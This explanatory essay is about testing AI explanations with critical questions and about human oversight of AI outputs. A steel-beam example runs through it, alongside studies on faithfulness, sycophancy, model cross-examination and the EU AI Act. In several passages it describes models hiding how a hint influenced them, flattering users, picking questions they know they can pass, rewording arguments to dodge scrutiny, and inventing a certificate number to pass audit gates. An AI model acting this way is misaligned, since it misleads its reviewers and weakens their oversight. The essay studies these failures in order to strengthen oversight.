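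Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Is Not Writing*, built the winning design into MAIKE, a chatbot that helps pupils revise essays. MAIKE first looks for weaknesses in the essay. One question generator then writes questions about weak passages, which it must quote, while three others write questions about the essay's logic, persuasiveness and treatment of opposing views. A judge picks one of the eight questions to start the conversation. The quoting rule should make generic questions less common, and a tool for checking AI explanations could copy it. The researchers tested MAIKE with 65 pupils, but they measured its effect on the pupils' writing, not how many of its questions were useful.

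### Using the questions to detect bad reasoning

Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence wanted a program to answer the questions too. For their corpus, NLAS-CQ, an OpenAI model wrote 4,000 short arguments covering 20 schemes and 100 topics, and experts kept the 3,566 that fitted their scheme, topic and position. The experts then answered 4,687 critical questions about 1,794 of these arguments with "yes", "no" or something in between, and their agreement score was only 0.42.

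Their example is an argument that gun owners should need training and a background check because drivers need a licence. The program should classify this as an argument from analogy and answer the question of whether owning a gun differs from driving in a way that weakens the comparison. If its answer is yes, it should flag the argument and show the reader that question as the reason. A reader who disagrees can then see what to dispute, which she couldn't do if the program only labelled the argument "misleading".

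A version of RoBERTa trained on the corpus answered the questions with an F1 score of 70.7, or 73.9 when also given background information. That information was the evidence the experts had given for their answers, so a program that had to find its own evidence would probably do worse. The scores also apply only if the program has already found the right scheme.

GPT-4, which had no special training for the task, scored 63.5, and the background information did not help it. It answered "yes" to 53.3% of the questions that the experts had answered "no", which Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence attribute to a tendency to accept most arguments. This error may be less common in newer models.

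### One explanation, three questions

Suppose the engineer asks about the bolt holes, and the assistant replies: "The holes are not a concern. They are close to the ends of the beam, where bending is smallest." A model might suggest any of these questions:

| Question | Type | What happens if she asks it |
|---|---|---|
| Is any other force on the beam large near its ends? | Useful | She learns about shear, which is largest there |
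| What assumptions does this argument make? | Generic | She has to find the weak point herself |
| Since only bending matters here, how small is it at the holes? | Misleading | She gets a correct answer, "very small", and stops worrying |

Shear is the force that tends to slide one slice of the beam past the next. With a load of 20 kilonewtons per metre over 6 metres, the shear is 20 × 6 / 2 = 60 kilonewtons at each end and zero in the middle, the reverse of the pattern for bending. So the holes may matter after all. The misleading question assumes what she needs to check, although it sounds more technical than the useful one.

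The benchmark's rules could penalise some of the questions she needs most. They treat a question as invalid if it introduces a concept that is not in the text, which is sensible when a model brings its own opinions into a political debate. But the assistant never mentioned that the beam might buckle sideways, so "Could it buckle?" might break the rule. An explanation can mislead by leaving something out, and a model that sticks closely to the text is less likely to generate questions about what is missing.

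### Who should choose the questions

It would be easiest for the assistant to end its explanation with a few critical questions. But if it overlooked shear in the explanation, it may well overlook shear again in the questions. If a steel dealer has told it to encourage reuse, it could also choose questions that it can answer well.

If the assistant chooses the questions, passing them could be no evidence that its answer is right. Suppose every wrong answer fails exactly one of six questions, right answers pass all six, and the engineer has time for three. If she picks three at random, half of the wrong answers will pass. The likelihood ratio for passing is then 1 / 0.5 = 2, which raises her belief that the answer is right from 0.5 to 0.67. If the assistant picks three that it knows it can pass, every wrong answer passes too. The ratio is then 1, so her belief should stay at 0.5, however impressive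 the replies are.

A separate model would not have the dealer's instructions, and it might not have the same blind spots. Favero and colleagues' tests with small models offer some indirect evidence. When Llama 3.1 judged its own questions, 53.2% of its choices were useful, the same as without a judge. With judges from other developers, 56.8% to 57.6% were useful. These differences are small, and ability may matter more than independence. In the competition's automatic scoring, GPT-4o scored 50.0% when it judged its own questions and 44.1% when it judged Llama's. In all these tests, the questions were about passages written by people. Nobody seems to have measured what happens when a model chooses the questions about its own explanation.

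She also can't find out from a separate model what steel the beam is made of. If the model is given only the explanation, it may treat bending as all that matters and unintentionally write the misleading question. A second copy of the assistant in a new conversation wouldn't be influenced by the earlier exchange, but it would still have any weaknesses that came from training.

Another option is to let neither model choose the questions. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026), which tests models' moral reasoning, the scheme a model uses determines which questions it is asked. *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for making AI agents' decisions easier to audit, similarly recommends schemes because they make criticism systematic rather than improvised. An assistant can't drop an awkward question from a fixed list, but it might avoid one by wording its argument to fit a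 different scheme. For example, it could present an unsupported figure as the result of a calculation so that nobody asks about its source. The engineer's firm could guard against this by always asking the six questions about expert opinion and letting a separate model add others specific to the explanation.

The firm would also have to tell that model what makes a good question. MAIKE's judge favours questions that pupils can answer without outside research, which suits a classroom exercise where they write without sources. For the engineer, the best question may be one she can answer only by sending a piece of the beam to a laboratory.

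## Putting the questions to the model that gave the explanation

The engineer could put off the laboratory test and type her critical questions into the same conversation. The assistant would answer them all in seconds. Its answers would help her only if the assistant defended bad arguments noticeably worse than good ones.

A few years ago that was a reasonable hope, because the faults in AI arguments were easy to see. In September 2020, *The Guardian* published an opinion piece by GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, on why people should not fear AI. *How persuasive is AI-generated argumentation?* (Hinton and Wagemans, 2023) uses a fixed procedure to identify the type of each argument in the piece, then check whether it is relevant, whether its reasoning holds up and whether its wording is clear. The paper describes five arguments in detail. Only one passed, the argument that GPT-3 serves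 humans because it does only what they program it to do. Another was circular, telling people not to worry because they had nothing to fear. A third relied on the authority of an unnamed "American reader".

*The Guardian*'s editors had assembled the piece from eight attempts, so the raw text was probably worse. Hinton and Wagemans also answered the procedure's questions themselves instead of putting them to GPT-3. Current models reply at length and stay on the subject. When researchers cross-examined nine of them in 2026, fewer than one defence in 200 failed because it was irrelevant.

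### Cross-examining nine models

*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) is the closest anyone has come to using Walton's method directly on a model. The researchers questioned models about 200 moral dilemmas. They chose dilemmas with no clearly preferable action, so they could not mark the verdicts right or wrong and instead measured how well each model defended its verdict.

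Suppose a dilemma asks whether a nurse should tell a family something that her patient wants to keep secret. The test has four phases:

1. The model gives its verdict, for example that the nurse should keep the secret out of respect for the patient's wishes. The researchers keep both the reasoning it generated before the verdict and the justification it wrote for the reader.
2. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 identifies the main argumentation scheme in each text and rewords that scheme's critical questions to fit the dilemma. One might be whether the family's safety matters more here than the patient's privacy.
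3. The model answers the questions.
4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 separately score the answers.

The judges score each answer, and then the defence as a whole, on three criteria from the philosopher Trudy Govier. Acceptability means that it is reasonable to believe the claims, relevance means that they bear on the conclusion, and sufficiency means that together they give enough reason for it. A defence fails if it gets the lowest mark on any criterion.

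With two judges each scoring two texts per dilemma from nine models, the 200 dilemmas would have produced 7,200 scores. GPT-5.4's reasoning is encrypted, which ruled out 400 scores, and refusals and technical faults ruled out another 22. Of the remaining 6,778 scores, 18.2% were failures, and two models accounted for about two-thirds of the failures.

| Model | Defences that failed | Same scheme in reasoning and justification |
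|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.0% | not available |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 3.3% | 79.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.3% | 78.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 7.5% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3% | 79.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 11.3% | 77.0% |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 12.8% | 66.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 50.6% | 58.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.8% | 62.5% |

Most answers that failed did so on sufficiency. They were believable and relevant but did not give enough reason for the verdict. Defences with low marks for sufficiency were about as long as those with high marks, but they used more words such as "might", "may" and "could" (about 13 per thousand words, compared with 9 in the rest). A judge found that a model had contradicted or abandoned its original argument in only 2.1% of cases.

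On at least a fifth of the dilemmas, a model's justification used a different scheme from its reasoning (last column of the table). Arguments from consequences made up about 8% of the reasoning texts but 16% of the justifications. A single model labelled the schemes, and many passages fit more than one, so some of these differences may be noise. If the rest are real, a reader who questions the justification may be testing an argument that played little part in the verdict.

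### The judges and the marking

The two judges agreed 89.6% of the time on whether a defence had failed, and a person settled the other 352 cases. Because failures were uncommon, agreement would have been fairly high even by chance. Two judges who each failed 18% of the defences at random would agree about 70% of the time.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the questions and marked the answers, and was also one of the models tested. It had the highest failure rate of all, so there is no sign that it favoured itself. GPT-5.4 failed Claude's defences for overall sufficiency at nearly the same rate as Claude did, but the judges disagreed about failures in 29% of those defences, so they often failed different ones. Llama's failure rate was high partly because it often ignored the required answer format, which left the judges scoring badly divided text.

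It isn't clear that a model should lose marks for qualifying its answer. Suppose the engineer asks about the bolt holes, and the assistant replies that the beam may not be safe and that somebody needs to check it for shear. That would be its most useful answer so far, but it could get a lower mark than an answer that insisted on the original "yes", because it no longer supports that "yes".

Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their marking records when a model narrows its claim but not whether the narrowing was justified. They also cite Walton and the logician Erik Krabbe, who pointed out that a discussion is pointless if one party avoids commitment whenever a difficulty comes up. Both points are fair, and moral dilemmas can't be used to determine which applies.

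Researchers could use questions with known answers to test whether a model's hedging under questioning helps to show if its answer is right. If a model qualified 60% of its wrong answers but only 20% of its right ones, an unqualified defence would be twice as likely when the answer was right as when it was wrong (a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.4 = 2), so the hedging would be useful information.

### Good defences of wrong answers

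Two models could reach opposite verdicts on the nurse's dilemma and each defend its verdict well. The test allows for this because it is meant to be fair to people with different moral views, so high marks are not evidence that a verdict is right.

Similarly, a judge could reasonably find the assistant's reasons for the figure of 275 acceptable, relevant and sufficient, but this particular beam could still be weak.

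Questioning a model can still expose defences that nobody should accept because they contradict themselves or rest on a false premise, for example. Henselmans and colleagues propose using their test this way, as a minimum requirement. They add that the same models failed separate tests of whether their moral verdicts were coherent, so a model that can defend a verdict may not hold to it consistently.

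### Whether the explanation is faithful

A faithful explanation describes what actually led the model to its answer. Suppose the assistant approved the beam because the engineer had mentioned her contractor's approval, but justified its "yes" with a bending calculation. The calculation could be correct and the beam sound, but the explanation would still be unfaithful. Asking about a correct calculation wouldn't reveal this.

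To measure faithfulness, researchers can ask a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint about the answer. If the hint changes the model's choice, they check whether its reasoning acknowledges this. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

Young ran the test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. When a hint invited the model to agree with somebody's opinion, as the contractor's approval might, the average acknowledgement rate was 53.9%.

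These rates depend on what researchers count as an acknowledgement. In earlier work, Young found that three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A simple keyword search also found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. Most users read only the answer, so they would usually miss the acknowledgement.

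Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object that tests of this sort look for failures that disappear as models improve. They propose measuring how well an explanation helps someone predict the model's other answers. For example, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. Five other models then predict its verdict on a similar patient, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is

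(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, it removes 30% of the prediction errors (0.09 / 0.30), so its score is 30%. Scores for the 18 models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that models have some information about themselves that an outside observer lacks.

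However, for between 5% and 15% of the predictions, depending on the model, all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading the explanation. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It let the car continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it swerved, which showed that it wasn't following that principle. No critical question about the principle would have revealed this, because the principle itself is respectable.

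*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tests faithfulness by asking a model what small change to a case would reverse its answer, then making that change. Similarly, if the assistant says it would reject the beam at a strength below 180, the engineer can start a new conversation and give the strength as 150. If it still says "yes", its account of its own reasoning was wrong. If it says "no", it passed this one test, but other factors may also have influenced the first answer.

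*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests of faithfulness are unsuitable for models' explanations of themselves, partly because asking a model to explain an answer may change how it reaches the answer. Testing a model while asking it for explanations may therefore reveal little about what it does when nobody asks for one.

### What models do when a user objects

Asking a question is gentler than telling the assistant it is wrong. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) studied how models respond when told they are wrong. They put 210 questions, some about facts and others seeking explanations or advice, to 14 models. They then challenged the answers with prepared remarks that contained no new evidence, ranging from "I don't think that's quite right" to "That's completely false".

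Models kept their original claim in 65% of the 32,340 replies, softened it in 18%, dropped it in 15% and replaced it with a different claim in 1.5%. In 85% of replies, they nevertheless apologised, praised the user or otherwise took the user's side, and 33% included an explicit apology. Models kept the original claim in 59% of the replies with an apology, compared with 68% of those without one. An apology is therefore a poor sign that a model has revised its claim.

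Keeping the claim was usually right, since about 96% of the models' first answers to factual questions were correct. But with so few wrong answers, the experiment provides little evidence about what models do when they are wrong, which is what the engineer needs to know.

When users attacked the evidence for a model's advice, models stood by the advice about 9 percentage points more often than their average for advice. Across all the challenges, only 12% of replies named a source, while 56% offered reasoning. An engineer who objects that a claim is baseless will probably get a longer argument, so she should ask for a specific document instead.

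In 57% of replies about health advice and 49% about legal advice, the model referred the user to another authority, often a doctor or lawyer. This could be sensible or evasive, depending on the case. GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in 0.8% of replies and the small DeepSeek 7B in 40%, so experience with one assistant is a poor guide to how another will respond.

### Building the questions into the system

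A developer can have the model apply the critical questions to its own reasoning before it answers, instead of leaving them to the user. In *Critical-Questions-of-Thought*, Castagna, Sassoon and Parsons (2024) had models plan their reasoning and then check the plan against eight questions, such as whether evidence supports the premises and whether the conclusion follows from them. If at least seven answers were favourable, the model wrote its reply. Otherwise it made a new plan. After five attempts, five favourable answers were enough, and after ten the model replied regardless of the result.

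Castagna and colleagues tried this with five models, including GPT-4o, on 40 reasoning and mathematics problems. GPT-4o marked all the answers, including its own, from 1 to 10. Average marks rose by about 5%. The researchers also tested two of the models using the method without the questions, and planning alone produced about half of those models' improvement. The rest may have come from the questions, but with 20 problems of each kind, differences of a few tenths of a mark are uncertain.

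In Castagna and colleagues' work, the questions seemed to make a model more likely to give a right answer it was already capable of, but there was no sign that they led it to an answer it would never have given otherwise. Training may help models that can't yet answer correctly, since *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* found that models did better on critical thinking tasks after learning to reconstruct arguments.

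ArgEval, a system from Imperial College London, calculates its recommendations from explicit arguments. Dejl, Williams and Toni tested it on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026). A language model reads clinical guidelines and writes arguments for and against each treatment. It gives every argument a strength between 0 and 1 and a condition for when it applies. For each patient, the system removes the arguments that don't apply and combines the rest with a fixed formula.

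One test case was an 85-year-old man with a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain. The system first gave surgery a score of 0.51, because it had not recognised that surgeons can't safely remove a tumour from there. The researchers clarified two definitions, and the arguments for surgery dropped out. Two arguments against it remained, with strengths of 0.88 and 0.7. Their combined strength was

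1 − (1 − 0.88) × (1 − 0.7) = 0.964.

Surgery starts at a neutral 0.5, so its new score was 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.964, or about 0.02. The weaker argument also affects this score, whereas Carneades counts only the strongest argument on each side.

The arguments are a faithful explanation of the score, because the system calculates it from them. They don't explain the strengths, such as why one argument has a strength of 0.88, because those come from a language model.

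ArgEval's main advantage is that corrections last. A chatbot that concedes a mistake in one conversation may repeat it in the next, but a change to one of ArgEval's arguments affects every later patient it applies to. After the researchers corrected this case, including the strengths of some arguments about radiotherapy, the share of scores that matched an oncologist's rules rose from 80.1% to 87.8% across 360 invented patients. A mistaken correction would also affect every later patient it applies to. The researchers knew the right answers when they made their corrections, and they leave studies with users to future work.

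The system can also use an argumentation scheme for recommending treatments, which has three critical questions: does anything about the patient rule the treatment out, do the guidelines show a net benefit, and is there a better alternative? Dejl and colleagues' results allow eight comparisons between versions with and without the scheme. Adding the scheme improved the match with the oncologist's rules in six and worsened it in two, and the average match rose from 69% to 77%.

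The best version of ArgEval reached 88.2%, about the same as asking the two underlying models directly (86.3% and 87.8%). The measure is lenient, because a score of exactly 0.5 appears to count as a match for "recommended", "maybe recommended" and "not recommended" alike. If so, a system that gave every treatment 0.5 would get a perfect score. The researchers also measured how well each system ranked the treatments, which reduces this problem, and the best versions did well on that too.

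### Asking another model to check the argument

A formula can't correct a badly constructed set of arguments, so developers often have another language model review it. Bąba and Chudziak (2026) tested this kind of review on argument graphs, diagrams that show which statements support or attack which others, in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*. They took 112 human-made graphs and made 404 faulty copies, each with one structural defect, such as a missing field or a claim that indirectly supported itself. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash reviewed every graph three times.

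Gemini caught between 96% and 100% of each kind of defect in at least one of its three reviews. But it also objected to 11 of the 112 correct graphs, and its verdict changed between identical requests on 6.2% of the correct graphs. It objected more often when a graph contained an exception, or undercutter, which is a premise that blocks an argument. It sometimes treated the exception as support for the argument.

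False alarms at this rate matter when most graphs are correct. If 5 graphs in 100 had a defect, the reviewer would catch nearly all 5 but also object to about 9 of the other 95, so roughly two-thirds of its objections would be mistaken.

An ordinary program found every defect without a false alarm, in about a millisecond instead of nearly three seconds. Bąba and Chudziak therefore recommend exact checks wherever they exist, and language models only for what those checks can't decide, such as whether a graph matches the meaning of a text. They did not measure how well Gemini makes such judgements.

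### Questioning one model and staging a debate

In debate, a different method that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue for different answers and a judge decides between them. A debater can attack any weakness in its opponent's case, including one that no list of critical questions covers. Henselmans and colleagues report that in experiments in 2023 and 2024, some with human judges, debate helped identify the right answer in reading comprehension, mathematics and coding. The researchers had to assign one debater a wrong answer, which made that debater less persuasive and more likely to concede. A model that had reached the wrong answer on its own might be harder to beat.

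## Using the questions in human oversight

An engineer judging one beam can spend an afternoon on it, but her firm may have to handle hundreds of AI outputs a day, including beam checks, cost estimates, contract summaries and emails to suppliers. The firm has to decide which questions are worth asking about which outputs, who should answer them, and what a reviewer may do about a bad answer.

### What a reviewer needs

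In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce its risks. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. By that measure, having a person approve every output is effective only if it reduces the likelihood or severity of harm.

Monitoring works only if the relevant information is available and the reviewer notices it and interprets it correctly. For the beam, a steel certificate has to be in the file, and she has to see that it covers a different batch and realise that this leaves the strength unknown. Critical questions can help her notice and interpret the certificate, but only if it is in the file.

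To intervene, a reviewer needs authority, skill, willingness and an accurate picture of the situation, and the time and cost must be bearable. A junior engineer who finds no certificate may lack the power to delay the job, or she may have it but know that her manager counts how many outputs she clears. Gaube and colleagues note that organisations can undermine their own oversight by setting productivity targets that reward quick acceptance. They also warn that people are bad at long stretches of passive monitoring, and that relying on AI can erode the expertise reviewers need.

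### Reviews that fail in practice

According to Lumbroso's *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), Ben Green argued in 2022 that policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms work as rubber stamps in practice. Gaube and colleagues cite Green for the related point that the presence of reviewers can create an illusion of control. This illusion can itself cause harm, because an agency that expects reviewers to catch errors may adopt a system it would otherwise have rejected.

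Lumbroso also describes later evidence from Virginia, where judges sentencing nonviolent offenders saw a ticked box if a risk score favoured an alternative to custody. Judges could follow or ignore the recommendation and still comply with the sentencing guidelines, so they didn't have to give a written reason either way. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that, at the same risk score, judges gave Black defendants sentences 12% to 24% longer than White defendants. A human decided every case, but the pattern only became visible when researchers analysed the sentences together.

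This failure differs from the one Green describes because the judges were using their discretion, and the disparity arose from how they used it. The score was also less likely to class Black defendants as low-risk than White defendants with the same recommended sentence. The study did not establish that introducing the score widened the sentencing gap.

Lumbroso acknowledges that it also does not show that written reasons would have narrowed the gap. People who have to justify a past decision to an audience whose views they know may simply rationalise it. The firm should therefore have reviewers answer the critical questions before they approve or reject an output, and preferably before they learn which verdict their manager wants.

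Figures on how often reviews fail are harder to find. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) used three language models to search 1,339 reported AI incidents for cases where people had relied on a system without adequate checks. Such reports became more common as AI use spread. But the database contains only reported incidents, so it can't show what share of reviews fail. Ibrahim and colleagues add that even skilled professionals may accept plausible errors when they lack the time or resources to check.

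### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. The current wording is in the European Commission's *Article 14*, part of its online guide to the Act. Providers, the companies that supply these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must enable the people in charge of oversight to:

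- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system safely

For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

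These duties overlap with the questions about expertise, field and opinion, but none specifically requires a reviewer to see the evidence for a particular claim. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard, because a reviewer can have it and still not know which output is wrong. Article 14 sets no minimum time for a review, so a firm could give its reviewers a warning, an override button and ten seconds per output. A regulator might well decide that this wasn't effective oversight.

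Article 14 does not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, confirms that the postponement covers the part of the Act containing Article 14. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites difficulties caused by late technical standards and delays in setting up national supervision. The engineer's assistant would probably fall outside both groups, so her firm would be using critical questions by choice.

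### Fifty hours of questions a day

Suppose the firm receives 500 outputs a day and reviewers ask all six questions about each one, taking a minute per question. That would take 3,000 minutes, or 50 hours, which is full-time work for more than six people. Much of this work would be repetition, because a question such as how often the current version of the assistant is right about old steel has the same answer for every beam check that day.

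The firm can therefore ask about expertise, field and hidden instructions once for each system and type of task. It should ask again when the developer changes the model, someone changes its instructions or staff start using it for something new. The questions about opinion, consistency and backup evidence concern a particular claim, so reviewers have to ask them for each claim where enough is at stake.

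At £60 an hour, three one-minute questions cost £3. If one output in ten is wrong and the questions catch 15% of errors, then by the earlier formula for deciding whether a check is worth its cost, they are worth asking when accepting an error would cost more than £3 / (0.1 × 0.15) = £200. The answers to the source questions can change this threshold. If tests show that the assistant is wrong about old steel three times in ten, the threshold for those beams falls to about £67.

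Suppose 100 of the 500 outputs are above the threshold. The case-by-case questions then take five hours a day. If the firm uses the assistant for four types of task, spends 30 hours testing it on each, and repeats the tests every 60 working days, testing adds an average of two hours a day. The total is seven hours a day instead of 50.

One minute per question is optimistic. A reviewer can see in a minute that the file contains no certificate, but obtaining one would take longer. If the evidence question took ten minutes, reviewing the same 100 outputs would take 20 hours a day, and the £200 threshold would rise to £800.

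The firm can't ignore the other 400 outputs either. A single £20 mistake isn't worth three minutes of a reviewer's time, but the same mistake in all 400 would cost £8,000 a day. Reviewing ten of them at random would take half an hour and give the firm a good chance of noticing an error that common.

### Recording which questions have answers

*TRACE*, the July 2026 proposal for auditing AI agents, specifies a standard record of the reasoning behind a decision. The record includes the claim, its argumentation scheme, the evidence, any objections and whatever is still missing. It ends with a verdict to accept, qualify, revise, defer or reject the claim. An agent may not make a lasting change, such as storing a memory or starting a plan, until this record exists.

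One measure in the proposal is critical-question coverage, the number of questions answered divided by the number that apply. If six questions apply to the beam and the record contains answers to four, coverage is 67%. In one example, someone argues that schools should fund music lessons to raise maths scores, because pupils who take music lessons do better at maths. The argument doesn't cover whether family income could explain both the lessons and the higher scores, or whether tutoring would be a better use of the money. It contains no answers to its critical questions, so its coverage is zero.

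Coverage can show a manager where work is missing. If reviewers answered the evidence question in only 40% of last month's beam checks, the firm might start asking for certificates when beams arrive. But coverage doesn't measure whether the answers were good, or even whether they favoured the claim, because a reviewer who writes "none" under evidence has still answered the question.

The proposal multiplies coverage by a measure of whether the record identifies the right scheme, rather than making coverage one of its hard gates, which a claim must pass however well it scores elsewhere. Multiplying the two would penalise a system for choosing a scheme with easier questions. The measure needs schemes that people have already labelled, which a benchmark can supply but a firm's everyday records usually lack.

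*TRACE* reports no tests of coverage or any other part of the design. It describes a benchmark and names results that would count against the proposal. For example, an agent whose memory depends on these records might do no better than an otherwise identical agent without them.

### How coverage becomes box-ticking

If the firm ranks reviewers by coverage, they can score well most quickly by pasting in the assistant's own replies. Suppose reviewers then complete the form for 98% of right outputs and 95% of wrong ones. The likelihood ratio of a complete form is 0.98 / 0.95, or about 1.03, so a complete form is almost no evidence that an output is right. A complete record with "the assistant confirmed the grade" as its evidence is less useful than a record with 83% coverage and the note "no certificate, strength unknown".

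*TRACE* acknowledges that people and systems may game a score, and that its gates check whether fields are consistent, not whether they are true. A model could invent a certificate number and still pass them. Lumbroso describes this kind of ceremony as rubber-stamping with more boxes to fill in.

Lumbroso proposes that each record should state what would have changed the decision, so that someone can test it. A second reader sees only the record and predicts how the decision would respond to a change in the case. The same model then starts fresh on the original request, once with the change and once without. For example, lowering the steel's strength to 150, as in the earlier test of the assistant's explanation, should reverse the approval, while changing the beam's paint colour should not. A failed prediction is a reason to investigate but not proof that the record is wrong, because the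 model's answers may vary anyway. Lumbroso gives a worked example of the test but no results.

A human reviewer may remember a case, so the firm can't show it to her again as if it were new. It can instead plant outputs with known errors among the real ones and remove the planted ones before anyone acts on them. If reviewers complete every form but approve 12 of 20 planted unsafe beams, they have 100% coverage but catch only 40% of the planted errors. The firm should also plant sound beams, or it will reward reviewers who reject everything.

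### Who should answer

The person with the best access to the relevant evidence should answer each question, and someone with less stake in the result should check the answer. Gaube and colleagues describe three layers of oversight that help divide this work. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs, systemic oversight with performance across many cases, and compliance oversight with legal and contractual duties.

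| Question | When to ask it | Who supplies the answer | Who checks it | What an ordinary user usually can't get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Once per version and task type | Developer | Outside evaluator | Error rates on right and wrong cases |
| Field | Once per version and task type | Developer, with the firm's own test cases | Outside evaluator | Results for her exact task |
| Trustworthiness | Once per version, and when a user's message suggests an answer | Developer and the company offering the assistant | Outside evaluator | Hidden instructions |
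| Opinion | Each high-stakes output | User | Independent reviewer | Documents behind a paywall |
| Consistency | Each high-stakes output | Independent reviewer who has not seen the AI's answer | A second specialist, if they disagree | Whether two AI systems share the same weaknesses |
| Backup evidence | Each high-stakes output | User, from certificates and tests | Independent reviewer | Measurements that nobody has made |

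A large firm can demand some of this information in its contract and run its own tests, but an individual has to rely on what developers and outside evaluators publish. Developers know the most about their systems but also want to sell them, so an outside evaluator should be able to test the version that customers use.

Each question also needs one named person who is responsible for the answer. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system, they found two official overseers and a risk that neither would take responsibility. They also warn that individual overseers can become scapegoats for the failures of designers or organisations. For example, it would be unfair to blame the engineer for missing an instruction she had no way to see.

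### When a question stays unanswered

*TRACE* requires that software never treat an incomplete record as an acceptance, and says that a verdict to defer should name the evidence that could resolve the decision. In a hypothetical flood rescue, a model gives a boat route a 92% chance of success, but the record shows that conditions are too different from those in which the model's predictions are reliable. The system holds the boat and sends a drone, which finds debris blocking the channel, so the boat takes a longer route.

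The engineer can do much the same by pausing the installation and ordering the £400 laboratory test. A missing certificate is only an undercutter, so it gives her no reason to scrap the beam. For a garden shelf, where a failure would do little harm, she might accept a lower proof standard and use the beam with a note that it is untested.

An unanswered question about the source affects every case of that type. If the firm can't find out how the assistant performs on old steel, reviewers should not rely on its approval of such beams. Until someone has tested the assistant, they would need other grounds for accepting each beam.

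When the firm can't wait for an answer, it should do whatever it would have done without the AI system, and a named manager should record the open question and take responsibility for the decision. For the workshop floor, the firm might buy a new beam with a certificate.
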